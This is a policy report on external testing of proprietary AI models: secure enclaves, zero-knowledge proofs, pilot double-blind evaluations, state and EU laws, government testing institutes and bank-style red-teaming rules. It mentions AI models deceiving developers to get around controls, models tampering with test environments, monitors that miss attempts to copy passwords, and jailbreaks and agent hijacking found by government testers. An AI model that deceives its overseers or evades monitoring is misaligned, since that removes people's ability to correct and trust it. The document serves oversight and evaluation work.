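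## Can a model be tested without its secrets being revealed?

The people who attacked chatbots at these public events never saw a model's parameters, but whoever ran the model could see every question they typed. That is fine for a public exercise, but not for a tester whose questions took months to write and lose their value once a developer trains on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because the developer won't hand over the model and the tester is unwilling to share the test.

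They define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when both pairs overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

A developer can supply a model without reading the tester's questions, but it wants to know that testers are staying within the agreed limits and protecting what they have seen. The easiest way to check is to watch them work, which reveals the questions.

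Testers have good reason to worry that their tests will leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and others that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Knowing the method can be enough to spoil a test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and controlled their emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout, so it wouldn't need to detect the test.

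The table compares four ways to deal with the problem. A secure enclave is hardware that hides a computation from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs.

| Method | What the tester can't see | What the developer can't see | What both sides take on trust | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
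| Supervised room | Whatever the developer keeps off the room's computers | Very little, since it owns the computers | The testers' discretion; the developer's word on what it shows and records | OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents |
| Remote access with agreed logging | Parameters and usually the model's design | Only what it promises not to record | The developer's word on logging and on which model is answering | Leading models, routinely |
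| Secure enclave | Parameters, and any code the developer redacts | Questions and answers | The chip's manufacturer and the software inside the enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Parameters | Nothing, since it runs the test | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Small research models |

### Rooms and remote connections

Testers can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers, much as METR and Redwood Research did in their summer pilot at OpenAI. A developer can show testers far more there than it would send them, because nobody can memorise billions of parameters.

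Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to show auditors even in the room. The auditors would then have to trust the AI's output, and the Hugging Face investigators found mistakes in their own AI-assisted analysis. The room also does little to protect a tester's own secrets, because the tester has to type them into a machine that the developer owns.

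Most outside testers connect to the developer's servers from their own offices. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for keeping benchmarks private, calls this arrangement "Trusted Model Owner", an accurate name, since the developer can read the questions. The two sides can agree that the developer will log the time and number of queries but not their text. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what those customers send. But Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this option, or whether anyone outside the company could verify that it kept the promise.

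The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, worked around the problem by testing OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping their fully private set away from the company's servers. This protects the private questions, but the published score comes from questions that may already have leaked.

A neutral intermediary could instead watch the whole test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to find someone they trust with both sets of secrets.

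### An enclave test, step by step

Suppose a tester has 500 secret questions about pathogens and a developer has a model whose parameters are secret. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test would go like this:

1. **Rehearsal.** The developer provides a mock model that accepts the same kind of input as the real one but contains nothing valuable. The tester uses it to write and debug the test program.
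2. **Launch.** One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that side the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine would find only scrambled data there. The enclave's operating system has no working keyboard, screen or remote login.
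3. **Attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just supplied, which stops anybody from replaying an old report.
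4. **Upload.** The developer sends the parameters and the tester sends the questions, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. **Approval.** Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own code if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. **Result.** Once both sides approve, the enclave puts the 500 questions to the model and releases only what they agreed on, perhaps a sentence such as "the model gave dangerous help on 35 of 500 questions". The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

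An enclave hides the tester's questions from the developer and the model's parameters from the tester, but both parties still depend on the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secret keys leaked, someone could forge an attestation. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company and a manufacturer would have to collude to break the basic guarantees, so the guarantees depend on the companies' incentives as well as on mathematics. Researchers have also broken earlier enclaves without collusion, for instance by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation, such as its timing.

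### Proofs and commitments

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer runs the test on its own computers and produces a proof that some fixed set of parameters, which it keeps hidden, gave the reported answers. Software turns the model's arithmetic into a huge system of equations and proves that they all hold without revealing the numbers in them. Anyone can check the proof, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

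The main obstacle is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. The method also protects only the developer's secrets, not the tester's. Bucknall and colleagues discuss two proposals for zero-knowledge audits, by South and others and by Waiwitlikhit and others, and point out that both let the model's owner see the entire audit. They knew of no work on proving that a developer is not logging a tester's questions.

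A proof about a hidden set of parameters is of little use if customers get a different model. A developer might be tempted to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a less cautious one. The answers alone may not reveal the switch. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues on a related trick, auditors who saw only a model's final answers did no better than guessing.

A cryptographic commitment can expose the switch. Before the test, the developer publishes a hash of the model's parameters, usually mixing in a secret random number so that the hash reveals nothing about them. Changing even one parameter would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different model with the same hash. During the test, the enclave computes the hash of the model it received and includes it in the signed result. After release, the servers that answer customers do the same for the model they run.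 If the hashes match, the released model is the one that was tested, and the tester has learned nothing about its parameters.

Checking the model after release is the hard part. If the developer only announces that its servers are running the committed model, the tester has to trust it. The servers would have to run in enclaves too, or produce zero-knowledge proofs, and either would be a large change to a commercial service. The commitment should also cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, since changing those can alter its behaviour as much as retraining does. A mismatch is a reason to test again but does not prove cheating, since the developer may only have repaired a flaw.

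As an easier first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers give each version an arbitrary identification number. Readers could then tell whether two reports concern the same model, if the developer applied the numbers honestly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes much further and proposes hardware that could prove a developer had run particular automated tests at regular intervals during training.

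### What the trials have shown

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 pilot of a secure enclave by OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI.

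The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing the test and agreeing to it. The pilot also let the tester see the model's architecture, which few developers would accept for a new model.

A test with real secrets followed two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27, 2026, that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used questions from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret questions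 about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

The protection against Google was weaker than this suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps:

- The model relied on some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect or restrict to an approved list of functions.
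- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company and part of the checking process, and AVERI knowingly accepted gaps in its checks. The arrangement still protected the questions better than an ordinary connection would have. Google could have read them only by building a leak into the code or interfering with the attestation, whereas questions sent to a normal server can end up in training data by accident. Brundage and colleagues say that the highest level of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet technically feasible, and the Gemini pilot fits that assessment.

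Trask and colleagues don't report the model's size, its scores or the cost of the test. The model ran on a machine with a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the chip held the entire model at two bytes per parameter, the model had at most 40 billion parameters. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 such chips, and the 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. So the trial shows that a company will put a commercial model in an enclave, but not yet that the method works for the largest models.

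The slowdown seems tolerable for simple questions and answers. The figure given in both pilots, under 5% for the H100, comes from NVIDIA and not from the pilots' own measurements. The slowdown is larger when testers look inside a model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, reports that the think tank Pour Demain used its service to run tools that record and alter a model's internal signals, and measured an overhead of 33 to 38%. That is still modest compared with the time people spend on contracts and code review, which Trask and colleagues consider the main bottleneck. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and intends to use what it learns in developing voluntary standards.

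### Where these methods stop working

An enclave works best for running a fixed test that both sides have approved, but red teams rarely follow a fixed test. In the 2024 pilot, reaching agreement took about 27 minutes. At that pace, a team that revised its program 20 times would spend about nine hours on approvals.

The two sides could instead approve a simple chat program once and let the testers type whatever they liked. The testers would get most of their freedom back, and the developer still couldn't read their questions. But the developer also couldn't tell whether they were keeping to the agreed subject or collecting thousands of answers to train a rival model. It would probably insist on some supervision, and closer supervision would reveal more of the questions.

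A model being tested for hacking ability may also attack the environment around it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop the test automatically if the model tampered with the software, because the software would no longer match its fingerprint. But the fingerprints they describe are taken when software loads, so catching later tampering would presumably require repeated checks.

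The result can also reveal part of what the enclave was protecting. If a developer could run the same secret test repeatedly and see the score each time, it could submit a version of its model that refuses every question about anthrax. A change in the score would show that the test asked about anthrax. Limiting attempts or giving the score only to the tester would help, but the developer would then learn less about what to fix.

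Developers face the same risk from the answers. A tester who sees the probability of each possible next word can get reliable results from fewer queries, but Bucknall and colleagues note that these probabilities can also reveal the size of a model's internal layers. They think legal agreements could plausibly manage that risk, so a developer might still want an NDA with a tester who uses an enclave.

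Cryptography also cannot establish that the test was a good one. An enclave could prove that a model refused 490 of 500 dangerous requests even if all 500 were too crude to fool any modern model. Keeping the requests secret makes this weakness harder to notice, because fewer people can criticise them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open. Secrecy prevents the developer from interfering with a test, but it also prevents the developer from helping to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic, which realised after an early evaluation by the group now called METR that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

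Many safety questions, such as whether a manager ignored a warning, aren't about the model. Answering them takes interviews and company records rather than computation on the model's parameters. An enclave can control who receives a score, but the contract still determines whether the recipient may publish it.

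## What do laws require, and what do government testers add?

Most laws on advanced AI require developers to describe their testing, but only a few require anyone outside the company to check it. Unlike a contract or a secure enclave, a law can make a developer give access to a tester it would have refused, or decide which officials may read information withheld from the public. The rules differ on whether an outsider must test or audit, what that person must be shown, what the developer may remove before publication, and who holds the complete version.

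### The rules and their status

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

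In the United States, states have legislated before the federal government. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027.

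Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028. Otherwise the three states' laws are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

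California's governor signed two more laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

Congress has not passed a law requiring audits, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require them nationally. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which listed no further action by early September.

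The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, encourages developers to let the government see advanced models before release. The other main arrangement is the White House accord that developers signed in September. No statute sets a penalty for ignoring either.

| Rule | Must an outsider test or audit? | What must the outsider see? | What may the developer remove? | Who holds the full version? |
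|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not routinely, but the Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | The access the Commission requests, which can include source code | The Act requires no public report on testing | The Commission holds what it requests, in confidence |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | Adequate access, information and time | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards, from a public summary | The developer and the EU's AI Office |
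| California SB 53 | No | Not specified | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | The developer, for five years |
| California SB 813 | No | Not specified | The verifier may redact its own annual report, on the same grounds | The verifier, for five years |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not specified | Similar to SB 53 | The developer |
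| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Same grounds as SB 53 | The developer, while a frontier model is in use and for five years after |
| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | Yes, every year | Materials, records, staff and systems | Similar grounds, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The developer and the Commerce Department |
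| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | Yes, continuously, by a licensed verifier | The same | The same, and private personal information | The developer, the verifier and the Commerce Department |
| White House accord | It calls for independent evaluation | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### Who has to let an outsider in?

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming. An annex refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so a developer's own staff can do all of it. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. This power is for investigating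 suspected problems, so it doesn't guarantee that an outsider will test each model.

The code of practice comes closer to guaranteeing independent testing. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similar to, and no riskier than, another that has already gone through the process. The second is for a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could plausibly need the second exception, since METR has turned down work for lack of capacity, but it could also make the exception easier to qualify for by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

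California requires only disclosure about outside testing. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, and it could comply by truthfully reporting that they weren't. But if its framework promises outside testing and the developer doesn't do it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer might recommend promising as little as possible.

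An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says this requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns.

Illinois requires an audit of whether the company complied with the law and followed its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to having three people red-team each model for a day, an auditor who confirms that they did so can report full compliance, even if a day was far too short. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal some weaknesses, but the Act does not require anyone to attack the model.

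Illinois's financial rules resemble the ones researchers have proposed for evaluators. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Whether Accenture could audit Anthropic would depend on whether "financial interest" covers only shares or also a joint business selling services built on Claude. The developer still chooses the auditor and can pick a different one the next year, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there. Illinois has no equivalent of that experiment's random assignment or surprise back-checks.

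#### Judging whether the safeguards are good enough

The FRONTIER Act bill would set up two levels of outside scrutiny. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

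To answer that question, a verifier would need evidence of how the model behaves when somebody tries to misuse it, which means doing some red teaming or relying on someone else's. Checking that the company held the meetings it promised wouldn't be enough. The verifier would also have to weigh scientific benefits against a small chance of many deaths, and experts could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test result.

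Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That protection might be necessary to get anyone to take the job, since a small nonprofit couldn't pay damages for a disaster, but it would also remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

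The bill would require a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company, or its development.

SB 813 is more cautious and doesn't require any company to hire a verifier. It offers a modest incentive, because if a model harms someone, a court can consider that the developer had an audit done to a standard identified under the law. The audit is evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive and doesn't give the developer immunity. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the law the first framework of its kind in the nation. The law will make little difference until the state approves some verifiers and developers choose to use them.

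### What the outsider gets to see

Under Article 92, the Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. Illinois could fine the same company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, amounts the company might choose to pay rather than comply.

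The code of practice deals more directly with the access red teamers want. It requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, which for some tests may include a version of the model with few safeguards or a view of its internal signals. It also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without express permission. An enclave can enforce that restriction technically, whereas the code relies on developers to comply, though a tester whose questions leaked could at least cite the rule.

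In Illinois, the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. But the company may keep the material on its premises, forbid copying, and restrict note-taking. An auditor who can't take proper notes on incident logs will find it hard to write a precise report about them. The report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so the auditor could mention the restrictions there.

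The proposed FRONTIER Act would limit such conditions for the largest developers. Their security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access. The verifier would also be entitled to see staff and systems, which outside assessors at OpenAI have had to negotiate for.

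The California and Illinois laws don't mention red teaming in their definitions of "deploying" a model, but they exclude giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore give testers an unfinished model without first publishing the report required for a release, and can't cite that requirement as a reason to refuse early access.

The other definition concerns reportable incidents. Developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Without this exception, a company would have to file a report each time its red team succeeded, and might respond by red-teaming less. But if a red team discovers a serious tendency to deceive, the state might learn of it only from a summary the company wrote.

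In both states, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't meet that part of the definition unless somebody was hurt, though a prosecutor could argue that another part applied. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable.

### Who reads what the public can't?

If an Illinois auditor's report says that a monitor misses 30% of attempts to copy passwords, as in the earlier example, the developer may remove that figure if necessary to protect its cybersecurity. It must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. A note such as "measurement of a security control, withheld to protect our systems" would probably be enough.

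The Act gives state officials access to the audit report on request, but only "with redactions", so they get the same copy as everyone else. The developer keeps the original. The auditor has also seen the figure, but the company can impose confidentiality, and the Act doesn't give the auditor a right to take the figure to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers have discretion over what they need to redact. An attorney general who suspected that a redaction hid an embarrassing result would have to find out some other way, perhaps by suing.

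The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted audit report that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, so it seems to have expected them to obtain full reports sometimes. But it didn't create a routine way for them to get one.

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the verifier of a very large developer would send its full report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it before the government read it. The company would then publish a redacted version. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought the company had removed too much, they could ask the department to compare the two versions, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The bill is less clear about compliance audits of smaller developers. One passage gives the department only a redacted report on request, while another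 requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

These American rules would all end silent redaction, but only in the documents they cover. SB 53 covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. It doesn't cover a report that METR or Apollo Research publishes under a contract, so the contract still determines whether readers learn about redactions.

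Redaction rights can also be too narrow for developers. Martinez (2025) points out that under SB 53 they apply only to published documents, while developers often hold other companies' proprietary information under NDAs. A developer that sends the state an assessment of its internal models might have to either break an NDA or submit an incomplete filing. The problem is probably manageable, since SB 53 requires summaries, which a developer can usually write without naming a supplier or quoting its data. The California Legislature also exempted those summaries from public records requests.

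Europe gives the regulator more information than California does, but gives the public less. Developers that follow the code send the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, a full report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and to keep it secure. A customer who wants to know how often a monitor fails might therefore learn more from a Californian document.

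#### Employees who talk to evaluators

SB 53 and the Illinois law also limit the secrecy a developer can impose on its staff. A developer can't use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and can't retaliate if they do. The protection covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so it should include many internal red teamers.

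Legal protection for an AI developer's employees who report a problem depends on whom they tell. California protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes embedded evaluators from METR or Apollo. An engineer would therefore have clearer legal protection for taking a warning to the attorney general than for telling an embedded evaluator, although the evaluator might understand it sooner. These provisions don't protect the evaluators either, because they aren't employees of the developer.

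### What a government institute can do that others can't

Two government bodies do much of this testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. Neither relies on a law that makes developers cooperate. Their advantages are their knowledge and developers' willingness to trust them.

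Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons, so an official with clearance can judge answers that a private tester can't. There has been some progress in passing the official's findings to the developer without revealing secrets. Anthropic described in 2025 how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, gave it a list of warning signs that people without clearance were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that distinguishes worrying questions from ordinary ones about reactors or medicine, without needing to learn the classified facts behind the list.

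Officials also have duties of confidentiality that don't depend on an NDA. A US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and dismissal. British civil servants can be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act for some disclosures. Developers may find this more reassuring than a contract with a small nonprofit, which probably couldn't pay for the damage if it leaked a model's parameters. But a government that collects secrets from every leading developer also becomes a very attractive target for foreign spies, whom criminal penalties won't stop.

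Government testers can test many companies' models without needing any of them as a customer. If a jailbreak works on one model, they can try it on the others and warn each developer privately. They can also compare companies publicly, which METR avoided in its report on four developers.

In September 2025, CAISI published such a comparison between American models and those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission or have to show it a draft. The US government also had an interest in making Chinese models look bad. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but an equally blunt CAISI comparison of American developers would be more reassuring.

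#### Tests with OpenAI in 2025

CAISI and the British institute's work with OpenAI in 2025 shows what such testers can contribute. CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf, and found weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI at first thought its other defences made these weaknesses harmless, but CAISI's testers got past those defences by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the model itself. OpenAI then fixed the problem quickly.

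The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, repeating its tests as OpenAI made changes. It had access that customers don't have, including to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed. Its testers reported a series of ways around the safeguards, and OpenAI used the reports to strengthen the safeguards.

Both exercises depended on expertise and on cooperation with OpenAI's engineers. As far as the public account shows, neither needed classified knowledge, so a skilled private team with the same access might have found the same flaws. OpenAI chose what to publish about its own repairs, but the examples are still useful evidence because it had little reason to exaggerate how badly it had misjudged a security flaw.

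A government test environment can be unsafe, as the British institute found when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. A future law that requires government testing would also need to require containment.

### Can the public rely on government testers?

Developers can usually refuse to give government testers access. The June executive order only encourages early access, and the British institute has no legal right of access. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts of the order asked for 90 days of access before release, and the final version asks for 30. PPC Land reports that the president had been due to sign the 90-day version in late May but delayed after industry objected.

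Developers still have reasons to agree to government testing. Government testers offer free expertise that a company can't buy elsewhere, and refusing might prompt a law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each called the June order an important step. Companies may also be more candid when testing is voluntary, since a company forced to take part can answer only what officials ask. The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer is most likely to refuse when it has something serious to hide or is under pressure to release on time. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory government testing before release, through the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In Europe, Article 92 already prevents developers from simply refusing.

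Government testing can also leave the public with very little information. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained on September 9 that the framework for reviewing models under the June order was confidential, and asked the president to publish it. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), a blog post about an August meeting between the White House and four AI companies, adds that the threshold for deciding which models qualify is classified. If that is right, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had skipped a test it was supposed to take.

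Testing can be useful even when its findings stay secret. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were worth fixing regardless of publicity, and publishing a flaw before it was fixed would have helped attackers. But a private warning protects the public only if the developer acts on it. A government could keep dangerous details secret and still publish which models it tested, how long it had with each, what access it received, and whether the developer had fixed the serious problems. That information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but some of it would embarrass companies, which may be why they would resist publishing it.

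Recent history supports the objection that governments change their minds. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025, and PPC Land describes the June 2026 order as reviving the kind of review he had abolished 17 months earlier. Newsday reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the British government said at the time that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers can therefore remove a whole subject from the work of a tester that depends on them, even if no developer objects to the testing.

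Putting an institute's duties into a statute would make them harder to abandon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on CAISI. A later president couldn't repeal such a law alone, though Congress could still cut the institute's budget. Having several governments test the same models also helps, because they are unlikely to all lose interest in a risk at once. Private evaluators' donors and clients change priorities too, but usually at different times from governments.

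Federal law could also weaken what the states have done. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. For the largest developers, the bill as introduced is stricter than Illinois's law on access and redactions, so a national standard that strict would be an improvement. If Congress kept the national standard but dropped the licensed verifiers, much as California dropped its audits, the country could have less outside scrutiny than Illinois has already enacted.

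## How could a policy combine internal and external testing of a proprietary model?

The European Union already has detailed rules on when a financial firm may red-team itself and when it must bring in outsiders. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Digital finance*. The act settles several questions that AI developers and evaluators still negotiate case by case.

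### How banks do it

Under Article 26, firms that regulators select must undergo a red-team test at least every three years. The testers attack the live systems that customers depend on. A firm may use its own employees as testers if the regulator approves, and the regulator must check that the firm has the resources for the test and has avoided conflicts of interest. Someone outside the firm, rather than the people who built its defences, must still research which attackers are likely and how they work.

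The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the past year. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement for external testing by adding one consultant to an internal team.

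A firm that uses its own testers must hire external ones for every third test. At one test every three years, that could mean nine years between external tests. Banks that the EU classes as significant, which the European Central Bank supervises, must always use external testers, even though they can best afford a skilled internal team.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team, the firm's top management, the testers, the threat researchers and the regulator normally know about it, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the defences further in. Afterwards, testers and defenders replay the attack together. The firm then writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and who is responsible for fixing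 it.

The regulator receives a summary of the findings and the repair plan, then issues an attestation. The attestation records the dates, what the test covered, whether the bank used internal testers, and which documents the regulator examined, but it doesn't have to list the weaknesses. Regulators in other EU countries can then accept the test instead of ordering another. The testers may not disclose the results without authorisation, and these rules don't require anyone to tell the bank's customers about the findings.

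### Where the comparison with AI fails

That secrecy is tolerable in banking because a regulator with power over the bank knows about the weaknesses. Few AI developers have such a regulator. If outside testers reported only to the developer and received a certificate in return, nobody else could insist that the developer fix the weaknesses, so an AI policy has to require more public disclosure than banking does.

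Testing every three years would also miss several generations of models. A bank's testers have agreed targets, such as a payment database, which they either reach or don't. But nobody can write a complete list of what a general-purpose model might do wrong, so a failed attack on a model is weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on a bank.

Several of the banking rules would still work for AI: setting a minimum testing time, treating mixed teams as internal, using outside research on threats, and issuing a certificate that states what the testers left out.

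### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They worry that an auditor could assess a system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor might approve the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally, or test a product whose filters the company relaxes the following week.

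| Level | What the auditor examines | Access | What a reader may conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
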